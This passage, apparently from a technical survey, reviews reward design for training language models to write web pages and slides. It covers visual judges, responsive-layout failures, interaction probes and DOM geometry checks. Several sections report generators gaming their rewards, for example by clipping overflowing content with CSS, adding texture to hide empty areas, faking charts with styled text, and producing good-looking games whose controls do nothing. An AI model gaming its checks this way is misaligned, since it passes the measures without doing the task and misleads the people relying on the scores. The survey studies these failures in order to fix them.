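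The main weakness is that GPT-4o supplied both the training reward and the final visual scores. By those scores, the trained 7-billion-parameter model was the best of 16, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.90) and GPT-5 (3.34). This could mean that it writes very attractive sites, or that 400 rounds of training taught it to produce what GPT-4o scores highly, which GPT-5 was not trained to do. Scores from a judge not used in training would have helped distinguish these explanations.

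Three front-end developers rated 101 of the generated websites for functionality and visual appeal, but not layout. Their ratings correlated with the reward model's at 0.76. They did not compare sites from before and after reinforcement learning. The judge gives a single grade based on four considerations, one of which is layout, so layout has no separate score, as in BoT-GRPO.

In *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two small generators called AesCoder. They trained both first on 358,000 examples of web pages and charts, then with reinforcement learning on web pages only. The reward gives a weight of 0.8 to GPT-5's score for a full-page screenshot, 0.1 to a syntax check, and 0.1 to a test in which a GPT-4o agent tries up to three elements of the page.

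GPT-5 scores the screenshot out of 100, and the 30 points for structure are the closest thing to a layout score in any of these web page runs. For the smaller generator, based on Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning raised the structure score from 24.36 to 25.31 and the total from 78.1 to 81.9. When GPT-5 read the code instead of the screenshot, and the reward had no interaction test, structure reached only 24.67. GPT-5 is instructed to judge whether the page is logical, organized and easy to follow, but its instructions don't mention overlapping or misaligned elements. The benchmark that produced these scores uses the same judges and instructions as the training.

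Xiao and colleagues provide better human evidence than *WebGen-R1*. On 100 requests, people compared AesCoder's pages with those of four other models. AesCoder won more than 55% of the time against two open models with around 30 billion parameters, and close to half the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's scores also put AesCoder-4B about level with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so its score does not look badly inflated. But nobody compared AesCoder with the version trained only on examples, so the human results support the finished model without showing what the visual reward contributed.

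### Faults made worse and faults left in place

The clearest case of training making layout worse is the GPT-5-nano run on slides, where a script measured the damage. It is less clear whether the generator exploited the judge. Pan and colleagues don't report GPT-5-nano's scores for the finished slides, and both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 rated those slides lower than the starting model's. The run is a layout exploit if GPT-5-nano's score rose while the collisions increased, but if the score stayed flat, training on a poor signal damaged the generator.

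WebCatalyst describes games that earned high rewards but looked worse, which is consistent with reward hacking, but it doesn't measure layout. Games with fewer features could even have fewer layout collisions.

There is better evidence that training leaves some faults in place. In the GPT-5-mini run on slides, 55% of the finished slides still had the wrong shape, compared with 15% under the best measured reward. GPT-5-mini's reward achieved 37% of that best run's reduction in the collision score, 38% of its reduction in empty areas and 17% of its reduction in imbalance. This comparison somewhat favors the best run, because its generator was trained on the same measurements. Human ratings avoid that problem and show a similar gap, with GPT-5-mini's reward achieving 16% of the best run's gain.

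The judges' blind spots did not predict which faults would remain. GPT-5-mini was much better at ranking slides by imbalance than by collisions, but imbalance improved less in its run. GPT-5-nano ranked slides by imbalance as well as GPT-5-mini did, but imbalance got worse in its run. The mismatch may arise because each model rated the faults separately in the detection test but gave a single overall score in training. Judges don't always lower an overall score for a fault they can detect. With only four faults and one reported run for each judge, the mismatch could also be a coincidence.

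Pages from *WebGen-R1* and AesCoder scored higher overall after training, but the published figures don't show whether overlapping elements became more common, became less common or stayed the same.

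## Window sizes and page states the judge never sees

A web page has more layouts than a training loop captures. The browser rearranges the page when the window gets narrower, and it draws new content when someone opens a menu or starts a game. BoT-GRPO's judge, for example, only receives pages rendered in a desktop window, so a page loses no reward for breaking on a phone.

### How a browser chooses a layout

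In CSS, an element's width in pixels stays the same in every window, while a relative width, such as 50%, changes with the space available. A page can also contain media queries, which apply a block of CSS only when the window or device meets a condition, such as being wider than 480 pixels (MDN, *Beginner's guide to media queries*). The width at which the layout switches is called a breakpoint. Many pages have three columns above a breakpoint and one column below it.

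According to Chrome for Developers, a phone browser normally lays out a page at a typical desktop width and then scales it down to fit the screen, which makes the text hard to read. An older set of browser tests, QuirksMode's *Meta viewport*, found a default width of 980 pixels in six of eight mobile browsers. On a phone 390 pixels wide, that default shrinks 16-pixel text to about 6 pixels.

The viewport meta tag, a single line of HTML, prevents this by making the browser lay out the page at the phone's real width. Media queries depend on the tag too. If a page switches from three columns to one below 800 pixels but lacks the tag, a phone browser that defaults to a width of 980 pixels still displays three columns.

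A missing viewport meta tag can easily go undetected in training. Playwright, a widely used browser automation tool, has a setting separate from window size that controls whether the browser takes the tag into account. If a script only narrows a desktop window to 390 pixels, the browser lays out the page at that width with or without the tag. The screenshot looks fine, although the page would be tiny on a real phone.

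### Code that fits at 1,440 pixels and overflows at 390

Suppose a generator writes this CSS for a row of three product cards:

```css
.cards {
  width: 1248px;
  margin: 0 auto;
  display: grid;
  grid-template-columns: repeat(3, 400px);
  gap: 24px;
}
```

In a window 1,440 pixels wide, the three cards and two gaps take up 1,248 pixels, leaving a margin of 96 pixels on each side. At 390 pixels the cards keep their width, so the first is cut off by 10 pixels on the right and the other two are off the screen. A visitor has to scroll 858 pixels sideways to reach the end of the row.

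Two changes fix this:

```css
  max-width: 1248px;
  grid-template-columns: repeat(auto-fit, minmax(300px, 1fr));
```

The browser now fits as many columns as it can, each at least 300 pixels wide, and divides the remaining space equally. This produces three 400-pixel cards in a 1,440-pixel window and one card per row in a 390-pixel window. The two versions look identical in a desktop screenshot, so a judge that receives only that screenshot can't score them differently except by chance, and training doesn't favor the version that works on phones.

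### How often generated pages break on phones

In *Does It Render Everywhere?*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how common such faults are. They gave eight generators screenshots of 60 web pages to reproduce. The generators were three general models, two commercial coding tools (v0 and Cursor), and three versions of DCGen, an academic system that builds a page in parts. The researchers removed generated pages that failed to render or depended on interaction, which left 254. They displayed each page in nine environments, made up of three combinations of phone and browser and six of desktop system and browser. Two experienced annotators then compared each page's rendering in Chrome on Windows with its eight other renderings, which made 2,032 pairs.

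Guo and colleagues used 203 of the pages to study the failures and kept the rest for testing detectors. Of the 203, 68% had at least one compatibility fault, compared with 40% of 60 human-written pages. Almost all the faults appeared on phones, with 67.5% of the generated pages failing only when moved from desktop to phone and 1.0% failing only when moved between desktop browsers. They do not give separate rates for the individual phones.

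They also had a vision-language judge rate the overall quality of the pages:

| Generator | Pages | Pages with a compatibility fault | Judge's score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 19 | 26% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33 | 42% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 43% | 6.2 |
| DCGen with Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 50% | 9.2 |
| Cursor | 14 | 79% | 7.3 |
| DCGen with GPT-4 | 25 | 84% | 6.4 |
| DCGen with GPT-5.1 | 28 | 93% | 7.7 |
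| GPT-5.1 | 43 | 100% | 8.6 |

GPT-5.1 had the third-highest score, but all its pages failed somewhere. v0 had the third-lowest score and the fewest failures. Across the eight generators, the rank correlation between score and failure rate is only 0.07. That estimate is imprecise with so few generators, but it doesn't suggest that pages scoring higher in the ordinary view are more likely to work on phones.

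Among the incompatible pairs, 88.3% had a failure that affected the whole page, and 13.4% had a fault in a single element, such as a stretched image. Some pairs had both, and a pair could have several page-level failures. The most common page-level failure, in 42.1% of incompatible pairs, was a desktop layout shrunk until the text was too small to read. In 23.1%, the page started at the wrong scale for the screen. Content ran past its container or the edge of the screen, as in the card example, also in 23.1%. Elements overlapped in only 5.5%.

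The causes in the code were mostly simple. Of the 139 generated pages with faults, 46% had a missing or misused viewport tag, 29.5% had rows that could not wrap onto a new line, and 19.4% had fixed dimensions. The generators could produce responsive design features, and 97.5% of the cases contained at least one, such as a flexible row or a grid.

This last figure is a warning for anyone who wants to reward responsive code without rendering it. *Figma2Code* (2026), a benchmark for turning design files into code, counts several features of the code, including relative units, flexible layouts and breakpoints. One of its measures is

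$$\text{RUR} = \frac{N_{\text{rel}}}{N_{\text{layout}}}$$

where $N_{\text{rel}}$ is the number of relative units in the layout rules and $N_{\text{layout}}$ is the total number of such rules. These counts cost almost nothing to compute. But the broken row of cards already uses a grid, and a generator rewarded for such features could add more of them without making the page fit a phone.

Guo and colleagues studied generated pages in general and did not compare models before and after training with a visual reward, so their results do not show that such a reward caused the failures. The generators also had a screenshot to copy and no instruction to support phones. Guo and colleagues removed pages that relied on collapsible menus, which are common in good phone layouts, and this could have affected the rate as well.

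The results show that many generators produce these faults before any further training, and a reward based only on desktop screenshots would probably leave them in place. Adding a phone screenshot might not help immediately. If a generator fails on phones as consistently as GPT-5.1 did here, all eight pages in a GRPO group may have the same fault, and their advantages won't distinguish a working layout from a broken one.

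### Games that looked good and did not work

*CogEvol* provides the clearest case of training damaging a page state outside the reward. A team from CogEvol Inc. and Tsinghua University trained models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters to write interactive teaching pages, including simulations, diagrams and games. Training harmed the games' function, not their layout, but a reward that never covers an open menu has the same gap.

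The original reward already compared the desktop version of a page with its tablet and phone versions, and it also scored the page's look and content. But it was based entirely on still images, so it didn't measure whether a game responded to a click.

In the third training run on the 4-billion-parameter model, games made up a third of the prompts because they were the weakest kind of page. Their score fell by 12.1 points out of 100, while the other kinds of page that received extra weight improved. An earlier run with few games had left the games score unchanged. The team concluded that more data could not solve the problem, because a game with an attractive opening screen could earn a high reward even if its start button did nothing.

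To test this, they retrained the model from the same checkpoint, with the same data and schedule, and changed only the reward. The new reward included the interaction probe, a script that operates the page's controls, and gave zero to pages that clearly did not work. Scores for games rose by 5.8 points instead of falling by 12.1. The average across all kinds of page rose from 54.2 to 61.7.

The larger model showed a bigger difference. The team had already trained a version of it with the old reward, and they rescored that version with the new reward. It got 18.8 on games, about 36 points below its score before this stage of training. The version trained with the new reward got 57.6. The two versions scored similarly on other kinds of page, and games make up only 60 of the 500 test pages, so their overall averages were only about 4 points apart, at 59.6 and 63.7.

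The controlled rerun is strong evidence that the reward caused the damage, but it changed the probe and the zero rule together, so it can't separate their effects. The scores of 18.8 and 57.6 need more caution because they come from the same reward that trained the better model. The published figures show that the old reward greatly understated the damage, which is slightly different from the reward hacking the team describes. They do not show the old reward rising on games, and the old judge's score for the larger model fell by 9.7 points.

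Two other checks suggest that the damage was real but mostly limited to games. The team tested pages by hand in both versions of the system:

| Result of manual test | Old reward (24 pages) | New reward (30 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully usable | 14 (58%) | 20 (67%) |
| Partly usable | 4 (17%) | 7 (23%) |
| Unusable | 6 (25%) | 3 (10%) |

All eight games in the second round were playable. But the prompts differed, and with samples this small, the difference in unusable pages could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.16). On EE-Eval, an outside benchmark of interactive computer science explanations, the old and new versions scored almost the same, 57.96 and 57.50. The new version ran without browser errors on 123 of 127 pages, compared with 116 for the old one.

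Even with the controls working, the testers still found overlapping elements on some pages. The team says the reward does not penalize this fault, even though one of its judges rates layout.

### What the interaction probe adds

The new reward gives each page a defect score from 0 to 1 in five areas and subtracts their weighted average from 1:

$$R = 1 - \frac{0.4\,d_{\text{visual}} + 0.3\,d_{\text{content}} + 0.1\,d_{\text{tablet}} + 0.1\,d_{\text{phone}} + 0.3\,d_{\text{interaction}}}{1.2}$$

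The weights add up to 1.2, so the probe, with a weight of 0.3, determines only a quarter of the reward. The phone check determines only about 8%. A page that is perfect except for a completely broken phone layout usually still gets 0.92. The published scores combine all five areas, so they don't show whether training improved the phone layouts.

Even when the average includes interaction, an unresponsive game can outscore one that works. Suppose one game ignores every click but has a defect score of 0.2 in each of the other four areas, while a plainer game works perfectly but has a defect score of 0.6 in each of those areas. The formula gives the unresponsive game 0.60 and the working one 0.55, so training would favor the unresponsive game.

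The team therefore gives zero to any page that meets one of these conditions:

- None of the controls that the probe can operate produces a change.
- A simulation's drawing area stays blank after the probe presses the start button.
- The drawing area stays blank in the tablet or phone version.
- A game has a single control, and it does nothing.

This hard-fail gate caught about 22.5% of pages from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and 12.5% from the untrained 27-billion-parameter one. In a sample of 128 pages, the gate scored 18 as zero. A human rater gave 13 of those some credit, though the average for the group was only 0.32 out of 5. The team accepts this disagreement because partial credit for dead pages would encourage the generator to write more of them.

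To detect whether a page responds to an action, the first probe compared the page's text and element positions before and after the action. Many simulations update a clock or counter on their own, so the probe could mistake that change for a response to a click. The current version records each shape the page draws, with its position and colour. It first leaves the page alone for a fixed time to record what changes unprompted, then counts only new drawing after an action as a response.

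The probe also presses start buttons and steps through diagrams before it takes the screenshot for the judges. Otherwise, a working simulation that opens with an empty canvas would look broken. The probe skips controls it can't operate properly, such as cards that must be dragged into the right slot, and does not count them against the page.

All this is fairly quick compared with the judge calls. On pages from the smaller model, rendering and probing took an average of 7.5 seconds, while the judge calls took 33 to 38 seconds. For the larger model's pages, the figures were 13 seconds and 60 to 63 seconds. The team estimates that an AI agent that understood each page and used it the way a student does would need from five minutes to tens of minutes per page, far too long for their training loop.

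The probe checks only that the page changed, not whether the change was correct. A generator could in principle pass it by making every button change colour. A layout fault can also pass, because a dropdown that opens behind a picture still changes the page. Catching that fault requires a measurement or an image taken while the dropdown is open, as in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*. *WebVibe* compares each state of the page with a reference and gives a visual score of zero to any state its script can't reach, so a generator can't avoid the check by writing a menu that never opens. But this requires a reference for every state, which most prompts don't have.

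### Building and running the whole application

Many web projects consist of several files that a build tool must combine before a browser can run them. A wrong file name can stop the build even if every file looks reasonable on its own. In *WebCoder*, Dou and colleagues address this with a verifier that builds and serves the finished application and then renders it in a browser. The reward is

$$R = G\,(0.6\,f_{\text{det}} + 0.4\,f_{\text{vlm}})$$

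where $G$ is 1 if all of these steps succeed and 0 otherwise, $f_{\text{det}}$ is the result of fixed checks, and $f_{\text{vlm}}$ is a vision-language judge's score. For an application built from a written description, the fixed checks count required sections and items in the rendered page. The verifier ignores the agent's own account of its work, and it deducts 0.1 if the agent runs out of time.

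This covers the whole application, but not all of its states. During training, the verifier does not operate any controls, and the judge estimates functionality from a screenshot. The published list of checks has none for narrow windows.

On the team's own benchmark, Webdev-Bench, where a separate agent operates each finished application, the interaction score still rose from 79.8 for the untrained model to 90.8 after training. The untrained model failed to deliver a running application on 5% of the 40 tasks, and those tasks scored zero. Its interaction score on the applications that ran was about 84, so more reliable delivery explains only part of the gain.

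On Vision2Web, an outside benchmark, the share of functional tests passed rose from 45.7% before training to 67.1% after. The whole gain came from more sites running. The share that ran rose from 48.5% to 80.3%, so the pass rate among running sites fell from roughly 94% to 84%. The additional sites may just have been harder, but the higher overall score is not evidence that individual controls worked better.

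*CogEvol* concludes that reinforcement learning destroys whatever the reward does not measure. *WebCoder* is evidence that this doesn't always happen. One possible reason is that its agent can run and inspect the application while writing it. Another is that it did not train specifically on games, where a good opening screen is weak evidence that the rest works.

### Fixed widths and random widths

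The most direct way to cover phones is to render each page at several fixed widths, as *CogEvol* does. A phone screen of 390 by 844 pixels takes 434 visual tokens under Anthropic's rules for image sizes, and a tablet screen of 768 by 1,024 takes 1,036, compared with 1,716 for a desktop screen of 1,440 by 900. Adding both would raise the image cost by 86%, or about $140 for a training set the size of ReLook's at the price used earlier. Full-page captures would cost more, because the same content usually makes a taller page on a phone.

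A generator can overfit a fixed set of widths, meaning that it learns layouts that work at those widths but not at others. Suppose the loop takes screenshots at 390, 768 and 1,440 pixels. The original row of cards passes at all three with this addition:

```css
@media (max-width: 800px) {
  .cards {
    width: auto;
    grid-template-columns: 1fr;
  }
}
```

The phone and tablet screenshots now have one column, and the desktop screenshot still has three. But at any window width from 801 to 1,247 pixels, the row remains 1,248 pixels wide and runs off the screen. This range includes 1,024 pixels, the width of many tablets held sideways. None of the three screenshots shows the fault, so even a perfect judge would miss it.

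Drawing the widths at random would give every width some chance of affecting the reward. If a script picks a whole number of pixels uniformly from 320 to 1,920, there is a 28% chance that the cards overflow at that width. With three independent draws, the chance of at least one overflow is 63%. If the judge always caught the overflow and subtracted two points for it, the average penalty with one draw would be 0.56 points, compared with zero for the fixed set.

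Every page in a GRPO group should get the same random widths. Otherwise, a page could score lower than the others because it was tested on a narrower screen. Random widths are also inefficient at finding faults that occur only in a narrow range. A fault that spans 20 pixels would appear in about one draw in 80. A script could instead read the breakpoints from the page's CSS and test one pixel on either side of each. In the card example, this would test the page at 801 pixels, where the overflow is worst.

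No known published training run has used random widths, so their effect on a generator is untested. A reasonable compromise would be to keep one phone width and one desktop width, which matter to most visitors, and add one random width between them. At least the phone rendering should use Playwright's mobile setting, so that a missing viewport tag affects the result.

### Comparing the layout across widths

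A program can also check many widths without sending an image to a judge. This approach comes from ReDeCheck, a tool that Walsh, Kapfhammer and McMinn introduced in 2017 for pages written by people. It loads a page at a series of widths and records the relations between elements, such as which ones are side by side and which one contains another. It then reports changes that suggest a fault, such as two adjacent elements starting to overlap, without needing a reference design. In the card example, it could detect that the last card extends past the edge of the window at window widths between 801 and 1,247 pixels.

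Guo and colleagues tested ReDeCheck on 408 pairs of renderings from the pages they had set aside. They compared it with two language models and with XCompat, a detector they built after studying the other pages. XCompat checks the viewport settings, then compares overflow, blank areas, overlaps and the shapes of matching elements. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from their published precision and recall:

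| Detector | Faulty pairs found | Sound pairs flagged | F1 | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeCheck | 66% | 40% | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.5, DOM only | 81% | 3% | 0.85 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5, DOM and screenshots | 89% | 13% | 0.78 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, DOM only | 81% | 3% | 0.86 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, DOM and screenshots | 68% | 6% | 0.73 | 8.5 |
| XCompat | 89% | 3% | 0.90 | 0.13 |

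ReDeCheck's main problem was its false-alarm rate of 40%. A good responsive page also changes the relations between its elements, for instance by stacking cards that were side by side, and a tool that flags this as a fault would penalize the pages that adapt best. ReDeCheck would therefore make a poor reward for such pages. XCompat did much better, but its designers had studied pages from the same eight generators, so it might do worse on pages from other generators.

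Adding screenshots lowered both language models' F1 scores. GPT-5.5 found more faults but raised many more false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.8 found fewer faults and raised more false alarms. Guo and colleagues suggest that harmless visual differences distracted the models from clearer evidence in the DOM, such as an element wider than the window. For this task, sending a judge more images could therefore cost more and produce a worse reward.

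The same kind of comparison can reveal faults unrelated to width. Arabic and Hebrew read from right to left, so a page in those languages should usually mirror its layout. The program described in *Runtime BiDi Structural Verification Catches Right-to-Left Layout Defects* (Yadav, 2026) renders a component in both directions, measures each block's distance from the side where reading starts, and reports a fault if the two distances differ by more than 2 pixels. A second check needs only the right-to-left version. The two checks together found 13 of 14 bugs reconstructed from real fixes to two design libraries and raised no false alarms on 43 correctly built components, although the second check flagged some correct borders in a separate test designed to challenge it.

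These comparisons work on one page state at a time. Guo and colleagues tested only static pages, so their results do not cover a menu that fits at 1,440 pixels but opens off the screen at 390. To find that fault, a probe would have to open the menu at each width before the program measures the page. Testing four states at five widths would take 20 renderings, though only a few would have to go to a judge.

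## Measuring layout from the page's own geometry

A script that reads positions and sizes from the DOM can check whether a button covers a heading without sending a screenshot to a judge. XCompat uses these measurements to compare one page at several widths. AeSlides uses them to reward a single rendering. Pan and colleagues describe the method in unusual detail, and most of it would carry over from slides to web pages.

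Their server loads each slide in a real browser and records the page size, the DOM and the bounding boxes. Rendering takes about three seconds and measuring about one more, and there is no fee to a judge's provider. They concentrated on layout because it influenced their annotators most. In a statistical model of annotators' preferences between pairs of slides, layout faults had a weight of 4.43, colour and style faults 2.49, and image faults and content faults about 1.6 each.

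### The four measurements

To measure the aspect ratio, the server opens the slide in a window 1,280 pixels wide and only 10 pixels high. Browsers don't report a page as shorter than its window, so in a tall window a slide with too little content could appear to have the right height. The script reads the height of the content, enlarges the window to match and takes a screenshot. If $x$ is the width divided by the height, and $\ell = \ln\left(x / \tfrac{16}{9}\right)$, the reward is

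$$R(x) = \exp\left(-16\,\ell^2 - 64\,\max(-\ell - 0.04,\; 0)^2\right)$$

The second term applies only to slides that are too tall, the more common error. A slide 900 pixels high, 1.25 times the correct 720, gets 0.05, while one too short by the same factor, at 576 pixels, gets 0.45.

The test for empty areas uses the screenshot. It converts the image to shades of grey and calculates how much the brightness varies in a rectangle 151 pixels wide and 201 high around each pixel:

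$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p \in \Omega}(I_p - \mu)^2}, \qquad F = \frac{\min(\sigma, 50)}{50}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the rectangle, $I_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$, and $\mu$ is the average brightness in the rectangle. A pixel counts as empty if $F$ is below 0.05, which means a standard deviation under 2.5 on a 0 to 255 scale. Because the rectangle is large, ordinary gaps between letters and lines don't count as empty. The test also ignores the slide's outer margins.

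Collisions come from the bounding boxes. For two boxes $A$ and $B$ with left, right, top and bottom edges $l$, $r$, $t$ and $b$, the overlap has width and height

$$w = \min(r_A, r_B) - \max(l_A, l_B), \qquad h = \min(b_A, b_B) - \max(t_A, t_B)$$

and the boxes overlap only if both numbers are positive. Suppose a heading runs from 80 to 480 pixels across and from 100 to 160 down, and a button runs from 440 to 600 across and from 130 to 170 down. Then $w = 480 - 440 = 40$ and $h = 160 - 130 = 30$, so they share 1,200 square pixels, about 19% of the button.

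The script counts an overlap only if neither element contains the other in the DOM, since a label is supposed to lie inside its button. It also counts elements that stick out of their container, such as a paragraph that ends at 430 pixels in a card that ends at 400, and elements that cross the edge of the slide. It skips invisible elements, and it ignores watermarks, corner badges and faint backgrounds unless they cover the main content. The collision score is a weighted total of the remaining events.

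A bounding box can be much larger than the text a person sees. By default a heading's box is as wide as its container, so if the words in the example end at 300 pixels, the button overlaps the box but covers no text. Browsers can also return a separate rectangle for each line of text, and using those would avoid this false alarm.

For imbalance, the script calculates the visual centroid, the layout's centre of mass, as fractions $(x, y)$ of the slide's width and height. Its distance from the centre of the slide is

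$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{x - 0.5}{0.05}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y - 0.5}{0.15}\right)^2}$$

On a 1,280 by 720 slide, a horizontal shift of 64 pixels counts as much as a vertical shift of 108 pixels, because people notice sideways imbalance more easily. A centroid at (0.56, 0.53) gives a distance of about 1.2.

### Combining the measurements

For each of the last three measurements, Pan and colleagues give a slide the full reward of 1 below a lower limit and 0 above an upper limit. Between the limits, the reward falls along a smooth curve, so small improvements there raise the reward. A slide that fails to render gets zero overall.

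Adding the four rewards together creates a problem in GRPO. The advantage of slide $j$ is then

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\, z_j^{(k)}$$

where $z_j^{(k)}$ is the advantage the slide would get from measurement $k$ alone, $\sigma_k$ is the spread of that measurement within the group and $\sigma_R$ is the spread of the total. The measurement that varies most therefore has the most influence. If one of four unrelated measurements varies three times as much as each of the others, it gets a weight of 0.87 and the others get 0.29 each. This is why the best AeSlides run rescaled each measurement separately before adding them.

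Pan and colleagues also trained generators with one measurement left out of the reward. The last column shows what happened to the measurement they had left out. Lower is better in every row except the first:

| Measurement | Starting model | Trained on all four | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides within 5% of 16:9 | 36% | 85% | 39% |
| Empty areas | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.093 |
| Collisions | 0.126 | 0.072 | 0.200 |
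| Imbalance | 1.545 | 1.111 | 2.289 |

Three of the four qualities fell well below the starting model's level when the reward did not cover them. When the reward left out collisions, for example, they rose by 59% while the other qualities improved, probably because a slide is easier to fill and balance if its elements may overlap. These results are stronger evidence of damage outside the reward than the runs with visual judges, because a script measured the damage and only the reward changed. They also show that training on a partial set of measurements can make a layout worse.

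### How generators exploited the measurements

Generators also learned to exploit geometric rewards. These rewards came from fixed rules, so the exploits below are not evidence about visual judges.

In AeSlides, the generator learned to control the measured height with CSS instead of adjusting the amount of content. A rule such as this one is enough:

```css
.slide {
  height: 720px;
  overflow: hidden;
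}
```

A slide with 900 pixels of content now measures 720 pixels high, so its aspect-ratio reward rises from 0.05 to 1, but the bottom fifth of the content is missing. `min-height` does the reverse, stretching a slide that has too little content. Pan and colleagues fixed this by deleting such properties before measuring the height. The fix works only if the list includes every such property, and CSS has other ways to cut content off, such as `contain: paint`.

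The generator also added textured backgrounds and background images, which made empty areas vary in brightness and so pass as content. The team now removes background images before this test and blurs the screenshot slightly to smooth out remaining texture. They corrected the measurements rather than adding explicit penalties because such penalties had made the generator quickly abandon every design that risked an error.

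*GLM-5* (2026) describes similar exploits in the slide training of a much larger model. The reward combines rules for the HTML and CSS, measurements of the rendered elements, and tests of the finished image for abnormal empty areas. During training, the generator cut off content that was too long and manipulated spacing to satisfy the measurements. The team changed the renderer to close these loopholes. The share of slides with exactly the right shape rose from 40% to 92%, and human raters preferred GLM-5's layouts to the older GLM-4.5's in 57.5% of comparisons. The two models differ in many other ways, so the preference result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. It also isn't fully independent support for AeSlides, because the projects share an author.

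*CogEvol* uses a mixed reward for its slides, which its generator writes as structured data instead of HTML:

$$R_{\text{slide}} = 0.6\,R_{\text{judge}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{rules}}$$

The judge scores how well the slide covers the requested content, and the rules check collisions, use of space, tables and charts. The rules went through five versions as the generator found ways around them. In one case, it avoided the chart rules by imitating charts with styled text, so the team added a penalty for fake charts.

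The team also found a bug in its code that made the rules convert coordinates in the wrong order. This weakened their signal, so training mostly followed the judge. At the worst point, the content score had risen by 0.46 while the layout score had fallen by 0.31, and 45% of slides had badly broken layouts. After the team fixed the bug, both scores improved together. Slide training raised the 27-billion-parameter model's layout score from 69.7 to 77.5 out of 100, as scored by a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

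### Are these exploits easier to correct?

Pan and colleagues argue that a team can usually diagnose and correct an exploit of a measurement, whereas a judge's errors are more opaque. The known cases support the claim about correction. A measurement gives the same result each time, so an engineer can delete `overflow: hidden` from a slide, measure it again and find exactly how much reward the property earned. Rodriguez and colleagues needed only one change to the rendering to stop their model from shrinking its drawings. By contrast, Pan and colleagues never identified which features of a slide earned extra points from GPT-5-mini.

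The argument is weaker for finding exploits. We know only about the exploits that someone noticed, and noticing them usually requires looking at the pages. CogEvol's coordinate mistake shows that a simple rule can fail for some time while layouts get much worse. Teams have also diagnosed exploits of visual judges, including CogEvol's attractive but broken games, though the solution in that case was to add a measurement. No study has compared how long the two kinds of exploit take to find or fix.

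Rules also need maintenance. Pan and colleagues say that their collision and imbalance measurements depend on repeated manual refinement, which takes considerable engineering work and limits how far the approach scales. Ordinary web pages vary more than slides, so rules for them would probably need more exceptions.

### Good measurements from a few safe templates

AeSlides reports one failure that could not be fixed by closing a loophole. When Pan and colleagues removed the KL penalty, all three layout measures improved. The share of slides with the right shape rose from 85% to 95%, the collision score fell from 0.072 to 0.041 and the imbalance score fell from 1.111 to 0.235. But the generator had stopped using most of its earlier designs and was reusing a few conservative templates.

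Each slide was sound on its own, so no measurement of a single slide could detect the problem. GPT-5-mini's average score also hardly changed, at 4.72 compared with 4.77. The problem was visible in the slides themselves and in the generator's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, which fell from 0.099 to 0.072. The team kept the KL penalty after trying an automatic measure of visual diversity, which gave higher scores to slides that ignored the user's instructions or clashed with the rest of the presentation.

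*Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Researchers at Peking University and Alibaba trained two Qwen models to write whole presentations in HTML, with a reward that adds font readability to the same four qualities. On PresentBench, a set of presentation tasks similar to the training data, removing the KL penalty raised the total score in three of four comparisons, by at most 0.07 on a five-point scale, and left it unchanged in the fourth. But the total comes from the same measurements as the reward, so it could not reveal a collapse into templates.

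Even a generator trained on a simple, exact measurement may fail to apply what it learned to less familiar kinds of requests. On presentation tasks from GDPVal, a benchmark of professional work, the project's untrained 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 for aspect ratio. The score fell to 0.70 after training on examples, and the four versions trained with reinforcement learning scored between 0.58 and 0.76. On PresentBench, by contrast, every version scored at least 0.99.

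### What geometry cannot tell

Designers sometimes overlap boxes deliberately, for example by placing a headline across a photograph or a number on the corner of an icon. Whether an overlap is a fault can also depend on the purpose of the page. *CommerceVibe* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write product advertisements in HTML, and its rules treat text placed over a product as a fault because it hides what the shop is selling. On a travel site, text placed over a picture might be the main feature of the design.

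The DOM gives one rectangle for an image or a drawing area, whatever it contains, so a check based on these rectangles misses labels that collide inside a chart image. AeSlides also leaves out the small shapes that make up SVG drawings. This avoids counting thousands of meaningless overlaps, but it probably misses some real ones in charts.

Positions and sizes also don't capture meaning. In the AeSlides annotations, which cover 21 kinds of defect, the most common was unsuitable image content, at 80.8%. A photograph of the wrong product can still be sized and placed perfectly. The measurements don't cover colours or fonts either. Pan and colleagues also note that taste differs between cultures and groups of users, so a single reward can't suit everyone.

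A page that omits text can score well because missing text can't overflow. Xu and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for advertisements that leave out most of their text. Their reward gives equal weight to rules, which cover text, product visibility and layout, and to a vision-language judge, which rates qualities such as visual hierarchy and consistent style. Training with this reward raised the overall score from 87.3 to 94.0 out of 100, but that score uses the same judge and largely the same rules.

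### Comparing a page with its target

When a generator has to reproduce an existing page, the target shows which overlaps are intended. Lai, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *WebRenderBench*, collected about 45,000 real company web pages and built a reward from three comparisons between a generated page and its target. A script first pairs up matching elements, mainly by their text, and then calculates

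$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{position}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{alignment}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{style}}$$

The position score of a pair is

$$\left(1 - \frac{|\Delta x|}{W/2}\right)\left(1 - \frac{|\Delta y|}{H/2}\right)$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the differences in position, and $W$ and $H$ are the window's width and height. In a window of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a button 96 pixels too far right and 54 too low scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the two elements lie on opposite sides of the page's centre line, the pair scores zero.

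The alignment score measures whether each element lines up with as many other elements as it does in the target, and the style score compares properties such as colours, font size and rounded corners. Repeated items, such as the links in a long list, count for less than unique ones.

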